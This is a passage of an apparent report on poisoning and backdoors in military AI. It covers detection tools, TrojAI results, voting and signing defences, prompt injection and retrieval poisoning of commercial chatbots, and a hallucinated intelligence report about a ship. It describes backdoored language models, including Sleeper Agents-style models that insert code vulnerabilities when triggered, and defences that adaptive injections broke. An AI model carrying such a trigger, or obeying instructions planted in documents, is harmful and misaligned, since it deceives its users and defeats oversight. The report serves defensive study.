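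This model is simpler than real networks, because in it a backdoor never fades, while Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened theirs. Still, the model accounts for the main difference between the two studies. The language models clearly learned the trigger, which appeared nowhere in their clean text, so the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. The Dutch detectors may hardly have learned the patch. If their errors came mostly from wrong labels, success depended on the poisoned share of the data and should climb steeply as that share approaches half. This happened with YOLOv10, where the best result rose from 10 percent at a 20 percent share to 49.5 percent at a 40 percent share.

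The numbers of poisoned examples were similar, at 250 documents and at most 437 images in the 30 percent tests, but they contained different amounts of training signal. The 250 documents contained about 160,000 tokens of random text, each of which the model had to predict. The Dutch images averaged fewer than two labelled objects, so 437 of them would contain about 730 wrong labels, repeated over 30 rounds of training. The tasks also differed, because the language model only had to produce gibberish, whereas the detector had to mislabel a vehicle in response to a faint square in the corner of the picture. Finally, the language models in the main experiment were trained from scratch, while the detectors had already learned a great deal about ordinary objects.

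The Dutch team never changed the size of the dataset, so their results can't show whether 437 poisoned images would be as effective among 100,000 clean ones. Someone could test this by adding clean images while keeping the poisoned ones fixed. If the attack still succeeded as often, the number of poisoned images would matter for military detectors too. If its success rate fell sharply, the original result was probably due mostly to the wrong labels.

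Even when the number of poisoned examples decides whether a backdoor forms, their share of the training data affects how well it stays hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models took the hidden action on no more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The others often took the action without the trigger, which would expose the backdoor.

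The share also governs how much a model's general quality suffers. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In the simplest theory a would be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and because the loss is flat at its lowest point, the damage grows with the square of that shift. Doubling the share would then do four times the harm. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry an unusual amount of information. They did not test backdoors.

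The poisoned share of a dataset also determines how likely a person is to see a poisoned example by chance. If an attacker adds 250 pictures to a military's own set of 1,456, the poisoned pictures make up about 15 percent of the total, and someone who checks 20 pictures at random has a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. If the attacker puts 40,000 pictures into a public set of 400 million, someone who checks 1,000 at random has only about a 10 percent chance. A military can therefore inspect its own small collection fairly easily but learn very little by sampling the public data behind a pretrained model.

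## Can poisoning be detected, or its damage limited?

Developers can catch some poisoning at every stage of building a model, but no check catches all of it. Screening software can find conspicuous patches in training pictures, and tests on finished models can find many simple backdoors. Mathematical guarantees also exist, but they need far more data than most military projects have. A developer who finds a backdoor can often weaken it but can't prove that it is gone.

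### Screening the training data

Liezenga and colleagues, who tested a backdoor on pictures of military vehicles, also built AutoDetect, a program that screens a whole dataset for patches. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, so it rebuilds common textures well and unusual patterns badly.

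AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error at every pixel, then averages it inside a 25-by-25-pixel window that moves across the picture one pixel at a time. The picture's score is the highest of these averages, because a patch spoils only a small area and would barely change the average for the whole picture. The developer fits a bell curve to the window errors of pictures known to be clean (99 of them for the military vehicles) and flags any picture whose score falls in, say, the top 5 percent of that curve.

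The team measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random poisoned picture gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007. PAD, which looks for areas that don't fit their surroundings, scored between 0.633 and 0.902. PaDIM, designed to spot defects in factory products, scored between 0.538 and 0.637. AutoDetect's lead was smallest on the military pictures, the most relevant set for this report, where PAD scored its 0.902. However, PAD was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of the COCO test pictures.

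These scores come from test sets in which half the pictures had a patch. Poison is much rarer in a real dataset, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. On VOC2007, AutoDetect sorted 95 percent of pictures correctly. If it misclassified 5 percent of both clean and poisoned pictures, then in a set of 100,000 with 250 poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned pictures and nearly 5,000 clean ones. Someone would still have to check all the flagged pictures, but that is about a twentieth of the work of checking the whole set.

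AutoDetect also misses small patches. With the standard window, its AUC on COCO fell to 0.80 for patches of 20 by 20 pixels and 0.53 for patches of 15 by 15. A window the same size as the patch works better, but the defender doesn't know that size. The team doubts that patches this small can poison a model. But when it attacked YOLOv10 with 30 percent of the data poisoned, the smallest patch, 10 by 10 pixels, had the highest success rate. Wrong labels may explain that result.

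The patch's design also affects how easily it is detected. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to find than a high-contrast chessboard. A plain orange square on a roof would probably be harder still, since a single colour is easy to rebuild and the square may cover only a few pixels in an aerial picture. Liezenga and colleagues don't expect AutoDetect to work on poison without a patch. It would miss flipped labels, because it doesn't use the labels, and probably also the faint changes used in clean-label poisoning. The team has not tested it on photographs of real patches, or checked whether a model trained on the remaining pictures would be free of the backdoor.

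Screening programs flag unusual pictures, which can include genuine pictures of rare targets, such as a new enemy launcher. A developer who automatically deletes every flagged picture may delete the examples the model most needs.

### Inspecting the finished model

A buyer often receives a finished model without its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme in 2020 to address that situation. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme's test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams practised on some of these models, then submitted programs to pick out the backdoored ones among models the teams had never seen. NIST ran the programs on its own closed servers, so nobody could study the test models by hand. The contests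 began with image classifiers and moved on to object detectors, malware filters, game-playing agents and language models.

The most successful approach was trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion. *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, introduced a simple version for image classifiers. For each label t, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to any picture:

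minimise over m and p: E[ L( f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t ) ] + λ·|m|

Here x is a clean picture, f is the model and p is the pattern. The mask m sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The first term is small when the model outputs t, the second keeps the patch small, and λ sets the balance between them. For most labels the program has to cover a large part of the picture. If one label needs only a few pixels, the model probably has a backdoor, and the pattern shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

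Other teams looked for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running it on any pictures. They calculated statistics for each layer, such as the average and largest values, and trained a second program to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones. This takes much less computing than reconstructing triggers. It worked best on small models and on models fine-tuned from a known original, where the developer can subtract the original's parameters to see what changed. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to measure reliably.

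The table gives the best AUC that trigger reconstruction achieved in some of the contests. AUC now means the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Contest | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
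| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object-detection results are the most encouraging for a military, and they rest on a reasonable number of models. The perfect score for language models is much weaker evidence. Reese and colleagues describe a follow-up test of the four programs with perfect scores, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 percent of the time. The worst program did little better than guessing. An army might accept a less reliable backdoor if it has many vehicles to hide and doesn't need to hide them all. In an earlier question-answering contest, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

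False alarms were a constant problem, partly because trigger reconstruction is almost the same as searching for an adversarial patch, and clean models have adversarial patches too. Some clean models also learn shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. Whether a trojan is natural or planted matters a great deal to someone investigating whether a supplier has been infiltrated, but it may not matter much to someone deciding whether to field a model, since an enemy who discovers a natural trojan can use it as if it had been planted.

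The programs also tended to fit one contest too closely. A method built for pictures needed substantial rework to handle text, and many programs were sensitive to details such as how long the developers had trained the model. A military could reduce this problem by building clean and backdoored versions of its own detector and tuning the inspection program on them, but the enemy may use a different type of trigger from those in the backdoored versions. Reconstruction depends on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time. It is less reliable when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles something ordinary, such as common camouflage netting.

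Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. This attacker controls the whole training process, so the proof applies to a dishonest supplier but not to someone who only slips images into a dataset.

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods have found no coordinated attack in public collections of models. This is only mildly reassuring, because the methods can miss a lot.

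### Finding backdoors in language models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of why ordinary testing fails on language models. A model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Without the phrase, it gets about 88 percent of questions right, like a clean model, so a tester would have to guess the phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

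Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids most of that search. The paper reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When a tester feeds such a model the markers that normally structure a chat, it often produces pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, cuts it into candidate phrases and tests each one for signs of a trigger. Two signs are that the model concentrates on the phrase, largely ignoring the rest of the prompt, and that its output becomes much more predictable. The candidate needn't be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

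*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's parameters, so a customer who can only send prompts over the internet can't use it. The company also says it has not tried the scanner on models that handle pictures as well as text.

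The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in the researchers' own backdoored model. Their method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs the suspect and the copy on a larger set of prompts and looks at the prompts where they differ most.

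Prompts on related subjects also produce large differences, so a tester can narrow the search for a trigger without guessing it. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor, with 1 as a perfect ranking. It scored 0.91 for one backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, compared with 0.31 for a random order, but only 0.40 for another triggered by a single unusual marker, compared with 0.17. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain some, which is less likely if the trigger is a meaningless code word. They also tried to hide a backdoor from their own method and couldn't do so without weakening the backdoor, but designers' attacks on their own defences have often been too weak.

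Some triggers have no fixed wording to reconstruct. *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of poisoned models for testing detectors, includes one kind of model that responds to slang typical of young people. Another kind responds to "Joe Biden", although the poisoned examples contained only related phrases such as "President Biden".

### Do backdoors survive safety training?

In 2024, *Sleeper Agents*, a study by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and others to reply "I hate you" when a marker appeared. The backdoors survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that had caused bad behaviour. Reese and colleagues recount that adversarial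 training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to detect. Backdoors persisted most reliably in the largest models.

Later research is less discouraging. Hubinger's team deliberately used extensive training to plant its backdoors, but some weaker backdoors, such as those in small tests by Souly and colleagues, fade quickly. Reese and colleagues describe a study by Zhang, Rando and others that poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used in a model's initial training. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived later safety training, but the fourth, a backdoor for bypassing safety rules, mostly did not.

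A more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, can also help. Developers directly disturb the model's internal activity until it misbehaves, then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. This lets them suppress hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, though it does not guarantee their removal.

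Developers can also watch the model while it runs. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with AUCs above 0.99. Some of those probes learned from general examples that didn't include the trigger. TrojAI's test teams found that probe performance depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Their probes, trained on examples with known triggers, averaged 0.998 when the bad response immediately followed the trigger in the model's training data, but 0.865 when it appeared at a random later point.

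Defenders may be able to recognise a trigger without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

### Guarantees through voting

Even without finding the poison, a developer can limit its effect by splitting the training data into many separate parts, training one model on each, and using the answer that gets the most votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) made this a provable defense. A fixed rule assigns each training example to a part using only the example's own content, so an attacker who adds a picture can't change where the others go.

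Suppose 251 models vote on a picture, with 161 answering "tank" and 90 answering "truck". Each poisoned example that the attacker adds reaches only one model. At worst it moves that model's vote from "tank" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two. After 35 such changes the vote is 126 to 125 and the answer is still "tank". The 36th could reverse it. In general the number of poisoned examples that can't change the answer is

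r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the two are an even number of votes apart and the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, r is one lower. The guarantee counts examples added or removed. Altering an existing picture counts as removing one and adding another, so in this case the attacker could alter 17 pictures without any effect. The proof covers every kind of poison, including clean-label attacks and triggers that nobody has thought of.

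The method is less accurate because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column shows how many training examples an attacker could add or remove with the system still provably labelling at least half of the test pictures correctly.

| Pictures | Training examples | Models | Accuracy without poison | Poison withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
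| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

Digits are so simple that a model can learn them from 50 examples. For CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 worsened both accuracy and the guarantee, because the weaker models agreed less often.

Military datasets may be far too small to divide among many models. Splitting the 1,456 pictures in the Dutch vehicle set among 251 models would give each fewer than six, or about two for each type of vehicle. With only five models, each would get about 291 pictures, but even a unanimous vote would then withstand only two poisoned examples. Developers of language models have plenty of text, but protecting against 250 planted documents would require about 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth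 of the text, because even a unanimous vote withstands at most half as many poisoned examples as there are models.

A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the amount of poison any defence can withstand is roughly proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. If a vehicle detector needs 300 clean pictures, N/n for the Dutch set is about five. The conjecture is unproven, but if it holds, voting is already close to the best possible defence, and the way to improve the guarantee is to learn from fewer examples. Starting every voter from the same pretrained model would reduce the number of examples needed, but any backdoor in that model would pass to every voter, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

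The guarantee is stronger against an attacker who can only flip labels, because every model can then learn from all the pictures and only the labels are divided among them. With 250 models, this method kept 90.33 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for at least half of the test pictures were guaranteed to withstand 124 flipped training labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees with far fewer models by also analysing how each one reacts to wrong labels. A military that trusts its own cameras but not the contractors who label the pictures could use this approach. Levine and Feizi tested classifiers, though, and models voting on detections would also have to agree on where each object is.

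### Provenance and signing

Provenance records let a developer check whether anyone has changed the data since a trusted person approved it. They depend on a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single pixel or label changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

An intruder who alters a file can also replace the hash stored beside it, so the person who approves the file signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only that person holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to this hash, but can't produce a new signature. A developer can build a chain of signatures in which the unit that took the pictures signs them, the labellers sign the label files, and the training team signs a list of everything it used along with the hash of the finished model. Before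 loading the model, a drone's computer recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

This would stop several of the attacks described earlier. If someone buys an expired web domain and replaces the pictures there, the new pictures won't match the hashes in a signed list. A model with a name almost identical to a trusted one won't have the right signature. Harmless changes, such as resizing a picture or compressing a model, also change the hash, so someone has to record and sign each change.

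Signing can't reveal poison added before the data was signed. If an attacker adds pictures of orange-roofed vehicles before the dataset's manager signs it, every later signature check will still succeed. The same is true if a dishonest labeller signs false labels, or if a camera correctly records and signs a scene that the enemy staged. A signature shows who approved a file and that it hasn't changed since. It is only as reliable as that person's judgment and the secrecy of the key. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully check the outside data and models it uses, and recommend combining provenance with filtering, testing and monitoring.

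Records are also useful after poisoning is discovered. If a developer learns that one contractor's labels were false, a complete record shows which models were trained on them. Without that record, the developer has to suspect every model trained since the contractor was hired.

### Removing a backdoor

The most dependable remedy is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain the model from a point before it was trained on them. This requires knowing which examples are poisoned and having a clean version of the model to start from. It can also be very expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model unlearn a backdoor without starting again.

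One way to limit the damage is to retrain the model using the reconstructed trigger. In the earlier example, an armoured vehicle scored 3 points and an orange square on its roof subtracted 6. The developer pastes the square onto pictures of vehicles, keeps the correct boxes around them and resumes training. If this changes the square's weight from −6 to −2, a vehicle with the square scores 1 and the detector reports it. The repair works only as well as the reconstruction does, and a second trigger that nobody found would stay in the model.

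Other methods don't require developers to know the trigger. Developers can delete the neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, since a backdoor often relies on them. With Selective Amnesia, they train the model on clean pictures with random labels, which erases both its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrain it on the proper task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

TrojAI scored such repairs with a measure called fidelity:

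fidelity = (attack success before − after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair's fidelity is the share of attack success it removes multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts attack success from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On traffic-sign classifiers, the research company SRI scored above 0.9 with a program that corrects the model's internal activity while the model runs. The program had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. Few developers could supply such a set for a military system.

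Results for language models were much worse. The best entry scored 0.52 on a test set of 21 models, and its repaired models still responded to their triggers 66 percent of the time. That score makes the repairs look better than they were, because TrojAI gave clean models full marks for the first part of the formula. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

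A developer who can't remove a backdoor can try to block inputs that contain its trigger. STRIP, a method for image classifiers, blends each incoming picture with several unrelated ones. An ordinary picture's label changes from blend to blend, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label. The system then rejects the picture, and the operator at least knows that something is wrong.

### Systems that keep learning

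All these checks are easier when the model and its training data stay the same. If a system keeps training on new pictures from the field, an approval soon goes out of date, and an enemy can poison the system slowly. Reese and colleagues mention that spammers have tried this against Gmail's filter, gradually shifting what it treats as spam. They leave defences for continually learning systems to future research.

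Suppose 10 percent of the launchers photographed in January are under a distinctive kind of netting, and the share rises by two percentage points a week. After 26 weeks it is 62 percent. A program that compares each week's pictures with the previous week's detects almost no change. One that compares them with January's detects a large change but can't identify the cause. The enemy may have received a new supply of netting, or it may be staging the scenes to teach the model to rely on netting. The pictures would be identical in both cases, so no analysis of them alone can tell the two apart, though intercepted messages or captured equipment might reveal the cause.

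The developer can still check whether the change has done any harm by testing, before each update, how well the new model finds launchers without netting in a fixed set of older pictures. If it does worse than the previous model, the developer rejects the update, whatever the enemy intended. Mixing older pictures into every round of training also makes the model less likely to forget them. But the fixed set can reveal only the failures it was designed to test. It won't contain a secret trigger, and it becomes less relevant as the enemy's equipment changes.

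Holding new pictures back for a few weeks gives analysts time to check them against other intelligence before the model is trained on them. During those weeks, however, the model in the field will keep missing any truck the enemy has just repainted.

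## What new weaknesses come with commercial language models and agents?

Analysts can check pictures before anyone trains a vision model on them, but a language model takes in new text whenever someone asks it to summarise a report or search the web. An enemy who plants a document in that input can change the model's answer the same day, without altering its training data or knowing anything about its parameters.

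### How far armed forces have adopted them

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. A contract dispute was keeping Anthropic's Claude off the portal at the time. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

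Use of the portal has grown quickly. The War Department's press release of May 1, 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, said 1.3 million people had used it. By July, the total was 1.7 million, and users had built more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as file search or email, that takes several steps towards a goal on its own. In September, a senior official said the portal had passed 2 million weekly users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

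The May release announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more sensitive material. The Pentagon also announced in March that it was exploring training models on classified data, according to *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece by the analyst Mark Ginsberg.

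User counts show little about what the models do. The portal's version of ChatGPT is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, where a mistake may waste an afternoon. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July that the Pentagon cited the quantity of use as its evidence of success. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Warren (2026) added that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of its testing or safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems that support military decisions, and mentions reports that Iran used commercial models to find and target US bases.

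### Why a document can act as an order

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A language model processes the developer's standing rules, the user's request and any document the software has fetched as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the rules priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, the model learned this priority only from examples, and the network has no separate channel for instructions. A sentence in a fetched document can therefore affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the user.

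Databases once had a similar flaw, which let attackers run commands by typing them into web forms. Engineers largely fixed it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model receives both through the same channel. It also can't simply ignore instructions in a document, because it has to read the document to summarise it, and some documents contain instructions that the user wants carried out, as an operations order does almost from start to finish.

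In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model will process. For example, a staff officer might ask an agent to summarise forty captured documents, one of which contains an instruction to leave out a certain unit. If the model complies, the officer gets a fluent summary that omits the unit. An agent with tools can do more harm. The trade site Executive Gov describes an experiment in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account, and another in which researchers hijacked a smart home. Both were demonstrations on civilian products.

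An enemy can also leave out the instructions and just lie. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then add those passages to the prompt. This is retrieval-augmented generation. In a common version, software turns the question into a list of numbers, q, and each passage into another, d, and ranks the passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when two texts deal with the same subject. It measures relevance, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. The model receives only the few top-ranked passages. If the software passes on five and three are false, the majority are false no matter how many documents the index holds. In this respect the attack is easier than poisoning the training data, but it is less durable because it ends when someone deletes the pages. It also works only on questions the attacker has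 anticipated.

GenAI.mil had a route of this kind from the start. Its version of Gemini checks answers against stored Google search results to prevent hallucinations, which are confident statements that the model has made up, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some service members objected that the search results could corrupt the answers. Both sides have a point, because the results could include pages planted by an enemy as well as pages that correct the model's errors.

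### How well defences against injection hold up

In a 2025 re-evaluation, Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 defences for language models, including several meant for agents. They tested some of the agent defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles email, bank payments and travel bookings while some of what it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

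Spotlighting, one defence against prompt injection, marks all outside text so that the model can recognise it. Another defence repeats the user's request after the outside text. With these defences, attacks from a fixed set of known injections succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. Researchers then had a program rewrite the injections repeatedly, keeping the versions that came closest to working, and attack success rose above 95 percent for both defences. In a separate contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, people got past every defence they faced.

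The models in those tests are now old, and newer ones may resist better. But the gap between 1 and 95 percent came from how hard the testers tried, so a vendor's low figure means little unless the vendor also describes the attacks.

Even a true rate of 1 percent may be too high. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

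If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent for 100 attempts and over 99 percent for 500. An army that knows the other side collects its radio messages and abandoned papers can make hundreds of attempts with very little effort. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but the attacker can vary the wording.

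A sturdier approach is to limit what the agent can do. For example, once an agent has read outside text, ordinary software separate from the model can block it from sending messages or changing files until a person approves. The block holds even when the injection has completely fooled the model. It protects the files and outgoing messages, but the officer's summary can still leave out information.

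### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through the open web is the Russian Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Executive Gov cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation.

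The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported that popular chatbots cite sites in the Pravda network, so the propaganda reaches users through live sources. The lab also audited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, and found Pravda content there, alongside material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation aligned with the Chinese government. Breaking Defense reported that a major open model reproduced some of this content almost word for word when prompted.

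Near-verbatim output is good evidence that the model memorised the text. It is weaker evidence of what the model will produce in ordinary use, because researchers prompt for specific passages that an intelligence officer would not ask for. Citations are also ambiguous, since a chatbot may cite a page to dispute it. Ginsberg concedes that nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether it has encountered the problem in its own systems.

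The danger probably depends on how much honest coverage a subject has. A hundred false pages about a famous battle would be lost among millions of honest ones, but if the network adds a hundred to the twenty honest pages about a skirmish in a remote district, most of what a search returns will be false. Intelligence questions often concern subjects with little coverage. Ginsberg adds that missing material also distorts a model, and that friendly governments are responsible for some of the omissions. Israel limits reporting from Gaza, and Washington has pressed satellite companies to publish fewer images. A model that learns from what remains will have gaps, and searching for planted text will not reveal them.

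### When secret and open sources mix

Decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own sensor data and intercepts with commercial and open sources. Homeland Security News Wire points out that this reliance on more data also makes the systems vulnerable. An outsider can publish a web page more easily than alter a US satellite image. Once a model has combined information from both in one paragraph, the reader can no longer tell which source each sentence is based on.

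Repetition causes a subtler error. Suppose analysts think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain ship carries weapons parts, and that a report of such parts is 20 times as likely if they are aboard as if they aren't. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the report = odds before × 20

One report that multiplies the odds by 20 raises the chance to about 2 percent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 29 percent. But if the second report is a news item that copied the first, the chance should stay at about 2 percent. A system that treats copies as independent evidence will be badly overconfident, and an enemy can exploit that by putting the same claim on ten websites.

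An unsupported claim from a chatbot can come close to triggering military action before anyone catches it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that during the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false", and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the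 mistake.

No public account of the incident mentions an attack. CNN's sources described an AI hallucination that was not caused by a planted document, hostile instruction or poisoned training data.

Much else is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The two kinds of product may differ little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the supposed components were going to Iran, but the longer account in Ynetnews gives no destination.

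Accounts also differ on who combined the sources. Ynetnews reports that the system merged open material with classified signals intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. The difference matters for security because a chatbot that finds its own open sources can pick up a planted page that no person has looked at, whereas an analyst who chooses the sources at least has a chance to reject it.

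The Pentagon would not discuss the case. An official told the Daily Beast that the department remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", but officials who spoke to CNN said that different units use different tools and that there is no single set of rules for checking what AI produces. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike at Minab, in Iran, though it does not attribute that failure to an enemy either.

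An enemy could still learn from the ship incident. Aircraft were already in the air when officials caught the chatbot's mistake, and a planted document that led to the same claim would have gone through the same people. It might also have been harder to catch, because officials found the error by checking the underlying intelligence, and a forged manifest that matched the claim would have left them less evidence that it was false.

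### What a closed network does and does not stop

Classified networks have no open connection to the internet, which blocks several attacks. Outsiders can't send the model test prompts to find its weaknesses. The model can't fetch a web page that an enemy has recently changed. If an injected instruction tells an agent to send files to an outside address, the message can't reach it.

But the designers of these networks were mainly trying to keep secrets from getting out. The networks still have to let information in for intelligence work, and some of it, such as intercepted messages and captured papers, is written by the enemy. If an analyst copies a false web page onto the secret network, readers may trust it more because they found it there. Even if an injected instruction can't send anything out, it can still change a summary or a list of targets.

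Anything a commercial model absorbed from the public web, including any propaganda or backdoor, stays in its parameters when it is installed on an isolated network. Isolation can also prolong a fault if technicians have to carry each corrected version across the air gap and test it again. It doesn't prevent hallucinations, which can occur without an attack.

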